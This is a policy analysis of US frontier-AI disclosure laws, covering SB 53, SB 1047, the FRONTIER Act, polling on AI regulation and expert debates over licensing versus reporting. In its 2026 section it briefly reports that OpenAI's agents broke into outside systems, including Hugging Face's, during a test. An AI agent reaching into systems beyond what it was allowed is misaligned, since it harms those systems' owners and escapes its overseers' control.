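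These arguments are much stronger against licensing than against disclosure. A company files an incident report after the event and can publish a safety framework while it keeps working, so neither gives China much extra time. An official who reads a report also has less power over what a model may say than one who can block its release. An accelerationist who uses these arguments against a reporting law has to believe that licensing will follow.

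### The precautionary case

The precautionary camp mainly objects that a company can obey a disclosure law and still release a model it has found to be dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this point about California's SB 53, which contains "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, still called the law a good first step.

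Others think no amount of reporting would be enough. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development. "Regulation is not enough," he told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate*. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

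The fear that responsible practices can legitimize a dangerous race is clearest in criticism of Anthropic. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading developer adopts good practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to set an example also pushes its rivals to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards "still woefully inadequate". Disclosure laws face the same objection, because published frameworks could make the race look supervised when nobody has the power to stop it.

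There is little evidence so far that disclosure makes legislators complacent. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and calls for stronger rules grew during the year. The year's accidents probably contributed more to that growth than the law did, but the law didn't end the calls.

Members of the precautionary camp also disagree about strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes a debate over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the most responsible developers in the lead. Disclosure fits more easily with the second strategy, since outsiders need information to judge which developers are responsible.

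### Critics who belong to neither camp

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, support disclosure, as the precautionary camp does, but oppose licensing, as many accelerationists do. They argue that licensing would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they instead favor resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and limit the damage. Their resilience measures include early warning systems, stronger defenses against attacks and the disclosure measures.

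The two groups also want different information. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. On that view, the most useful data would show how people use and misuse AI products. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project team behind *AI 2027*, argues that the earliest and most important users will be the AI companies themselves, which can put a new model to work on research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If so, the most valuable reports would describe what companies do with models they haven't released.

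Both camps can support "transparency" and still disagree about what a bill should require. Narayanan and Kapoor consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs, and they do not expect to merge the two worldviews. They warn that even the "easy" policies will be "a huge challenge in practice".

A fourth group concentrates on harm that AI is already doing. In August 2024, Arnold and Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described the feud between this group and safety advocates, using the nicknames "ethicists" and "doomers". The ethicists pointed to the poor working conditions of people who label training data and to the use of AI for surveillance. They dismissed talk of extinction as hype, or as a trick by technology companies to distract people from the harm their products were causing. Many doomers, in turn, treated existing harms as trivial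 compared with the catastrophes they feared. Politics made the feud worse, since the ethicists' concerns were close to those of the left and many doomers had more in common with libertarians or national security hawks.

Arnold and Toner thought both groups could support public incident tracking, independent audits, disclosure of training data and test results, more government expertise, and clear liability. They argued that the feud was helping industry lobbyists by keeping the groups from working together. That is plausible, but their main evidence is that federal bills had stalled during the feud, and they concede that regulating over industry's objections was always going to be difficult.

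The laws that passed later gave the ethicists little. SB 53's frameworks and incident reports concern catastrophic risk, so they don't cover a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their race. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but call them "wholly incomplete". They blame earlier failures to regulate data collection and market power, and want a new agency to handle those problems as well as safety testing. Such critics need not oppose a frontier disclosure bill, but they have little reason to work hard to pass one.

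### The fear that licensing will follow

AI companies opposed SB 53 as the start of a slippery slope when it was awaiting a vote in September 2025, according to *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025). OpenAI warned legislators that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". The comparison suits the argument because CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act, also began as a way of gathering information. The 1970 law required studies of projects' environmental effects, and its critics now blame it for delaying housing.

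Supporters also described SB 53 as a beginning. MultiState (2025) called it a small step that "lays a foundation for policymakers to build from". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicted that disclosure would supply the information future AI policy would need. Readers who feared more rules could take this as a warning, though it reassured those who hoped for them.

The example of the two legislators shows when the fear justifies opposition. A restriction removes 10 units of benefit, and the sceptic, who puts the chance of danger at 2%, gains 1.8 units from learning the truth first. But a disclosure law might also raise the chance of a needless restriction by 20 percentage points, because the new office's staff look for more to do or the public takes every report as proof of danger. The sceptic thinks there is a 98% chance that the danger isn't real, so he would expect to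 lose 0.98 × 0.20 × 10 = 1.96 units. That is more than the 1.8 he gains, so he may reasonably oppose the law even if complying with it costs nothing.

| Estimate that the danger is real | Gain from knowing the truth | Loss if needless restriction becomes 20 points likelier | Net result | Increase at which gain and loss are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.98 | −1.08 | 9 points |
| 2% | 1.8 | 1.96 | −0.16 | 18 points |
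| 5% | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 47 points |
| 30% | 7 | 1.4 | 5.6 | 100 points |

In this example, people who put the danger at 10% or more cannot lose. They would restrict the system even without the evidence, so a needless restriction leaves them no worse off. Only sceptics can lose, and whether they do depends heavily on their guesses. A sceptic at 3% would gain 2.7 and lose 1.94, so he should support the law. But if the reports were worth only half as much as the full truth to a sceptic at 2%, a 10-point increase would be enough to turn him against it.

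How a bill is drafted can affect this fear. California's legislature would have to pass a new law to tighten SB 53's thresholds, which would give sceptics another chance to object. New York's office can tighten some requirements by itself. Safety advocates see California's rigidity as a weakness, but it may also make the law easier for sceptics to tolerate.

The best evidence that stronger demands follow transparency laws comes from Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, helped pass the California, New York and Illinois laws. In June 2026, the month before Illinois's governor signed the last of them, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He proposed a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed safety tests.

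Opponents who expected supporters of disclosure to ask for more were therefore right about the most prominent corporate supporter. But this does not show that disclosure laws make needless restrictions more likely. Amodei says he chose transparency in 2025 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and that better evidence could later justify narrower, binding rules. He attributes his change of mind mainly to the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos model, and a company could have discovered that ability without any disclosure law. By December 2026, none of the three states had required a license to release a frontier model.

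### Judging a measure by its sponsors

Few people read a long technical bill, so many judge it by what they know about its backers. In October 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said its lobbying threatened startups. The charge doesn't fit SB 53 well, because the law's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. It would fit a mandatory approval rule better, since a large company can afford tests and lawyers that a growing rival cannot.

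Critics of corporate power are suspicious of the same sponsor for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public.

The proposal for embedded evaluators shows how much the sponsor can matter. These outside experts work inside an AI company, with access similar to an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. When Amodei proposed them in September 2026, Sacks questioned the likely evaluators' ties to Anthropic, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). Later that month, President Trump announced an accord in which leading developers agreed to accept such evaluators. A columnist who strongly distrusts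 the AI companies called the accord "the right first step" in Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). But the accord was also voluntary, so the change of sponsor may explain only part of the warmer reception.

### Adding stronger demands

A November 2025 memo by Americans for Responsible Innovation shows how advocates turn a disclosure bill into broader regulation. The group said SB 53 lacked four things a federal law would need: a way to verify companies' promises, minimum standards for those promises, flexibility as technology changes, and a mechanism for emergencies. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced eight months later, included licensed verifiers, minimum requirements for frameworks, and the power to suspend a model. These provisions correspond to three of the memo's four complaints, though nothing shows that the memo led to them.

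Each addition addresses a real weakness but also changes who can support the bill. A legislator who believes in reporting but fears government control over AI could vote for SB 53's duties, but supporting the FRONTIER Act would also mean accepting emergency suspensions.

Some later plans combine information-gathering with much stronger powers. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November 2026, campaigned for an agency that could inspect AI companies, block releases and order shutdowns. The same month, Amodei published five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which mainly produce information. They also include speed limits on AI that helps build its successors and a general requirement to pace progress.

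Much of the criticism focused on the restrictive parts. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had no plan for controlling the officials themselves and that large companies would end up writing the rules. He called the proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the rogue AI in the *Terminator* films, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). An attack on the whole proposal could also make the audits and evaluators it included less likely to be adopted.

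### Preferring no law to a modest one

Accelerationists showed most clearly that they preferred no law when the White House rejected Utah's disclosure bill outright. Townhall's columnist argues more mildly, preferring the voluntary accord to "years of rulemaking" by agencies that move much more slowly than AI. Someone who expects a modest law to expand can reasonably prefer a pledge that produces the same information, because it gives no agency new powers.

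On the precautionary side, there is no comparably clear case of someone opposing a state disclosure law because it was too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation comes closest, but it objected to using SB 53 as the national standard, which could displace stronger state rules. Krueger and Casar want far more than disclosure, but calling for a moratorium or a ban doesn't mean they would oppose incident reporting.

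The numerical example shows when a precautionary advocate would have reason to oppose a disclosure law. Suppose the law makes legislators complacent and therefore less likely to restrict a system that is dangerous. Each time they fail to act, society suffers 100 units of harm but avoids the 10-unit loss from a restriction, for a net loss of 90. If the chance of action falls by 20 percentage points, the legislator who puts the probability of danger at 30% expects to lose 0.30 × 0.20 × 90 = 5.4. That is less than the 7 she gains from the information, so she should support the law. If the chance falls by 30 points, she expects to lose 8.1 and should oppose it.

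At least some people who want strong rules are willing to start with modest ones. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin recommends passing measures that already have support in both parties and mentions whistleblower protection and incident reporting as candidates. He is warier of a broad AI bill, because winning enough votes to override a presidential veto might mean weakening it until it was not especially useful.

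### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is the best test of whether a milder bill can pass despite these disputes. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The table compares the final texts.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, plus some costly modified versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue |
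| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days; 24 hours if danger to life is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm or an imminent threat, 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

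In SB 53, Wiener dropped every SB 1047 provision that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. He also gave up some purely informational duties, including audits and the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. SB 1047's penalty for a first violation that caused harm could have reached $10 million for the cheapest model it covered, ten times SB 53's maximum.

Several participants changed their positions. Anthropic told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, after amendments it had requested, but did not endorse the bill. It later endorsed SB 53. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, had considered SB 1047 heavy-handed, but in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* it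 welcomed SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment while giving the state useful data. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and criticized SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and presented the law as part of a national baseline only in 2026.

Calmer politics is a poor explanation for SB 53's passage. Narayanan and Kapoor write that sceptics of catastrophic risk came together as a camp in 2024, especially during the fight over SB 1047, so SB 53 faced opponents who were already organized. The White House was also hostile, and Albergotti reported that it saw the bill as another reason to block state AI laws. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but it voted before Wiener added most of the disclosure duties in July 2025. At the time of the vote, the bill mainly covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, so the result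 is weak evidence that the controversy had faded.

SB 53's weaker content better explains why Newsom signed it. When he vetoed SB 1047, he complained that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. SB 53 also singles out the largest models, so his complaint still applied, but companies no longer faced a ban on release. The expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto also recommended disclosure, which gave him a respectable reason to sign. Its influence is hard to separate from the effect of the weaker text.

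New York's governor similarly removed a ban on releasing dangerous models when rewriting the state's bill. Illinois, however, enacted an annual audit requirement in 2026 with the support of OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. None of the three state laws lets officials block a release.

### How positions moved in 2026

In 2026, the leaders of several AI companies moved toward the precautionary camp. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall.

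Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of September 12. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior. He now argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because he feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as poorly controlled as the one in July, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed embedded evaluators first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training.

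Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators too. He welcomed federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for them, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported evaluators but didn't want a handful of organizations to control AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe.

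The President did not move with them. He called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described his approach as "all gas, no brakes". Sacks told companies that they were free to slow down by themselves but should not expect a government approval process or permission to form a cartel. The September accord was consistent with this position, since the developers agreed to outside evaluators but Congress gave no official the power to stop the developers.

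According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic already waits 14 days before it lets a new model that advances the frontier help with research on future models, except for safety work. At the end of November Amodei went further and asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He also postponed the main training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Casar replied that "laws are better" than blog posts and called again for a ban.

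Support for stronger powers now crosses party lines. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were already negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar before the midterm elections over a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, with a right of appeal to the federal courts. The same bill could include both incident reporting and this blocking power, which accelerationists fear most, even if a senator wants only the reporting.

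## How divided voters, legislators and experts are

Most of the people quarrelling over AI policy are investors, researchers, officials and campaigners. Their quarrel would be a bigger obstacle if voters and legislators had split along the same lines. People often call such a split "polarization", but the word covers several conditions, and each would obstruct a disclosure law in its own way:

- If experts disagree, legislators get conflicting advice about what companies should disclose.
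- If the parties disagree, a bill usually passes only where one party controls both the legislature and the executive.
- If a party's own members disagree, its leaders have reason to keep a bill off the floor even when a cross-party majority would pass it.
- If the groups dislike each other, which political scientists call affective polarization, people may reject a measure they would otherwise accept because of who supports it.

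### What voters want

In 2025 Gallup asked a national sample of adults to choose between maintaining government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI faster, even if that meant fewer rules. Some 80% chose the rules, 9% chose faster development, and 11% were unsure. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, is a think tank concerned with technological competition with China, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. But the question combined AI safety with data security, so some people who chose the rules may have been thinking mainly of their privacy.

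A May 2026 survey of about 750 Republican voters covered measures closer to those that legislatures have debated. According to the *AI Models Republican Voter Survey topline* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 71% said the law should require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. Another 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. ARI is a campaign group, and not all its questions were neutral. One asked respondents to choose between "We've got to let the private sector cook", a remark by David Sacks, and a promise by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to keep things safe. They preferred Bessent's statement by 71% to 12%, but someone with no view on AI policy could also prefer a promise of safety.

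The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 65% thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The question did not mention incident reports, and few voters are likely to have an opinion on whether a company should have 72 hours or 15 days to file one.

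The parties differ more when pollsters ask how worrying AI is. The table compares Gallup's 2025 question with three polls from 2026. The September figures come from an AP-NORC Center poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The October figures come from a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, summarized in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The August figures come from a survey of 1,000 adults, which its pollsters describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

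| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety and data security rules even if development slows | 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | October 2026 | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| AI is bad for society | October 2026 | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| High risk of human extinction | October 2026 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Opposed to a data center in their community | August 2026 | 76% | 52% | 24 |
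| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | October 2026 | 66% | 36% | 30 |

The gap is smallest in Gallup's poll, on keeping rules, but that poll is the oldest and predates President Trump's order against state AI laws. The ARI survey suggests most Republicans still favored mandatory testing five months after the order.

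How divided people are may also depend on a law's subject. In the October poll, 73% of adults, including majorities in every partisan group, saw a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems. A bill that requires developers to report cyberattacks therefore starts with more agreement than one about AI's effect on inequality.

### How wording and trade-offs change the answers

The AI Policy Institute, which also favors AI safety rules, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices in June 2026, each with a counterargument. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the only options were a temporary ban and no rules, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. Most voters will accept a ban to avoid having no rules, but they prefer mandatory standards,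 so support for a ban depends on the alternative offered.

Support also holds when poll questions mention competition with China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). In April 2026, Change Research asked voters more bluntly whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Most still did, but Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents (*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026).

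In a CNBC poll quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), about 55% of people who identify with Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. The majority opposed a pause rather than regulation, since the option they chose assumed that Congress would be writing rules.

Many of these opinions are probably weak. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 22% of voters were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), only 3% were unsure about his handling of immigration. People with no settled view can still pick the cautious-sounding answer in a poll, and a campaign against a particular bill could change their minds.

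Voters agree much less about who should make the rules. Balara reports little agreement on that question in the Fox poll. Democrats now doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), most likely because a Republican administration would be doing the regulating. Democrats who want strict rules but distrust the federal officials who would enforce them have good reason to defend state law, so the fight over preemption has some basis in public opinion.

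### What the midterms measured

After the November 2026 elections, some news reports described AI as a decisive issue and others as one that hardly mattered, because the pollsters had asked different questions.

In NBC News' exit poll, 56% of voters said data centers were a "crucial" (23%) or "major" (33%) factor in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also gives a figure of over half. The networks have long pooled their exit polling, so the two results may come from the same interviews.

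The 56% figure is not high for a question that lets voters name any number of major factors. Roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many named the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026).

Questions that let voters pick only one issue give a much lower figure. In an NBC poll before the election, 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said after the election that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. CNN's exit poll apparently didn't offer AI as an answer, so it can't confirm or contradict these figures. The six top concerns listed in The Blaze's *Early exit polling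 shows very unhappy voters* (2026), from the economy at 39% to crime at 3%, add up to 100%.

The exit poll also asked about data centers, which people oppose for reasons that have little to do with how a developer tests its models. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily told Newsweek that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike. These results are strong evidence of how voters view local construction, but they don't establish a mandate for safety audits. CBS News did find, however, that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good were also opposed to data centers nearby.

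A member of Congress might lose few votes by opposing a disclosure bill. As a rough calculation, suppose AI decides the votes of 1% of the electorate, as Cygnal found, and these voters hold the views the AI Policy Institute measured, with 78% for mandatory standards and 8% for no regulation. A member who votes against standards then risks losing a net 0.7% of the vote, or 2.1% if AI decides 3% of votes. Losses of that size could unseat a member in a close race, but most races aren't close, and some of these voters would have backed the other party anyway.

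By contrast, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, told Politico in September that AI was consistently one of the top issues, if not the top one, among voters he met at home, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Foster was leading a push for a select committee on AI, so people who wanted to talk about AI were likely to seek him out. Voters can also feel strongly about an issue that doesn't decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

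### What legislators do

Recorded votes on AI measures have often been lopsided. The California Senate voted 37–0 for SB 813, and since the chamber has 40 members, some Republicans must have voted for it. A Utah House committee approved that state's disclosure bill without dissent, and only one US senator voted to keep the moratorium on state AI laws.

Such votes probably exaggerate how much legislators agree. SB 813 doesn't oblige any developer to hire an auditor, so opponents had little to vote against. In Congress, a divisive bill may never reach a floor vote that would show who opposes it. The Utah bill never got a vote in the full state Senate, so nobody knows how many Republican senators would have defied the White House.

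Joining the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is a weaker commitment than a vote, but it is voluntary and public. The caucus began on November 19, 2026, and Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists 29 members, including its three co-chairs. The eight Republicans make up fewer than 4% of their party's House members, and the 21 Democrats about 10% of theirs. But Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers the Republican presence notable because the White House has so firmly opposed AI regulation. Three of the eight represent Utah, where the White House had attacked the disclosure bill nine months earlier.

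The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills, but its members want very different laws. One member, Greg Casar, wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Two others, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, wrote the FRONTIER Act together but now disagree about whether states should be free to pass stricter laws. The caucus had not endorsed a particular disclosure law when it began.

Ten House members, three of them Republicans, sent a more specific letter to the leaders of both parties in September. Led by the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer, they asked the leaders to "immediately take up legislation that would strengthen AI oversight, security, and transparency". They noted that OpenAI had taken about a week to learn that its own model had hacked Hugging Face, and wrote that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition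 calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. This is close to a direct argument for compulsory incident reporting, and both Obernolte and Trahan signed the letter.

By contrast, the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had told CNN a few days earlier that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people building it, and that any regulation should be a partnership with the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. The House then recessed until after the midterms.

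Republican leaders did not all agree with Johnson. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was already in talks with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar on an AI safety bill, largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, according to LaCasse. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, was planning an investigation of OpenAI and called the company's test "reckless". Republicans in Congress disagreed about whether to regulate frontier AI at all, and the side that included the President and the Speaker could stop a bill.

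### What experts agree on

AI researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Experts have agreed far more about testing and audits. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about what the leading developers should do, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release and have third parties audit their models. But the question was about good practice rather than law, so a company's employee could support audits and still oppose a legal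 duty to have them. The specialists had also chosen to work on AI safety or governance, so probably few of them thought the whole subject was overblown.

Neither survey compared people's estimates of the danger with their own views on disclosure. The best evidence on that link is still the joint essay in Asterisk. Its six authors disagree by decades about when AI will match people, but they want the same audits, disclosures and whistleblower protections. They attended a workshop on their disagreements and are not a representative sample of the profession. Still, if disagreement about risk usually led to disagreement about disclosure, they should have been among the least likely to agree.

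Disagreement about risk matters more for stronger measures. Krueger's demand for a moratorium depends on believing that the danger is great and close, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing partly because they doubt that it is. Experts will therefore give legislators conflicting advice about licensing frontier models, though they mostly agree about requiring incident reports. A bill that combines the two, as some in Congress now do, makes the reporting requirement vulnerable to the dispute over licensing.

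### Why broad support has not produced a federal law

Most Republicans and most Democrats say they want rules, so disagreement among voters is a poor explanation for the absence of a federal disclosure law. But few of them vote based on the issue, so a politician who blocks a bill seldom loses votes over it. The people who do act on the issue are better organized and disagree more. Donors can finance a campaign against one sponsor, and a president can threaten a whole bill with a letter. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. But a donor who wants no new law doesn't need to win many elections, because Congress passes nothing unless its leaders act.

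The division within the Republican party therefore matters more than the one between Republican and Democratic voters. A Republican legislator who supports mandatory testing agrees with most Republican voters but defies the Republican president. The parties also differ over state law, as the split between Obernolte and Trahan shows, but that dispute is about whether the states or the federal government should make the rules.

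There is less evidence about hostility between groups, because these polls asked people about AI and not about one another. Investors and safety campaigners trade insults, which shows that hostility exists among activists, but activists have still worked together on transparency. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to publish the details of its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, according to LaCasse.

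Voters could still divide by party. AP-NORC found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, which suggests that voters don't yet associate the issue with one party. But 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and many Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centers. If Democrats make AI regulation one of their main causes while Trump continues to call the danger a hoax, some Republicans who now favor mandatory testing may start to see it as a Democratic policy.

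## Objections on the merits and in court

A disclosure law can have public support and still be ineffective or unconstitutional. Critics argue that such laws come too early, change little, burden small firms and expose secrets. Some of these critics have no financial stake in the outcome. Elon Musk's xAI is asking a federal appeals court to block a California disclosure law, arguing that it violates the company's freedom of speech.

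### Waiting for evidence

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued in December 2024 that governments should go beyond existing law only "once we understand the marginal risks" of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems. This is a reasonable argument against a ban, because a ban based on a guess can stop useful work and legislators are usually slow to repeal one.

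Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the argument for waiting for more evidence fails for rules that produce evidence. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Thin evidence may justify delaying a ban, but it can't justify delaying a rule meant to supply the missing evidence, because the evidence might then never arrive.

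Nine of their 15 objectives require developers to document a model's existence, its intended uses and scale, internal and third-party risk assessments, plans for reducing risks, monitoring after release, security, computing resources, and shutdown procedures. Two more would give the public redacted versions of these documents and let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers. The other four are a government AI institute, labels on AI-generated content, whistleblower protection, and incident reporting.

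Casper and colleagues rated seven jurisdictions against the list in February 2025. Their ratings add up as follows:

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

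The US row seems to cover only federal measures, since it does not reflect California's 2024 law on labeling AI content. California, New York and Illinois have since adopted several of the objectives.

The distinction between the two kinds of rule has limits. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, so it also restricts conduct. An opponent can also ask for evidence that a particular reporting rule will be useful. Casper and colleagues say the main downside of registering a model is some unnecessary paperwork. That is a fair description of a short form filed by a few large companies, but less so of all 15 duties together.

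Scholars disagree about this less than they used to, and some now use "evidence-based policy" as an argument for disclosure. Casper and colleagues criticized a 2024 web article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, but that article called for strong evidence only for "highly committal policy". In July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group published a successor in *Science*, "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy". It argues that policy should draw on evidence and also speed up its production, for example through more disclosure by developers and protection for outside researchers. The co-authors include Narayanan and the three leaders of California's expert group.

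Casper and colleagues suspect that industry often asks for evidence to gain time. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a 1990 paper in which Fred Singer called the science of climate change too uncertain for drastic action. Both sound much like recent statements about AI. S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped with its campaign to delay regulation, later said a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

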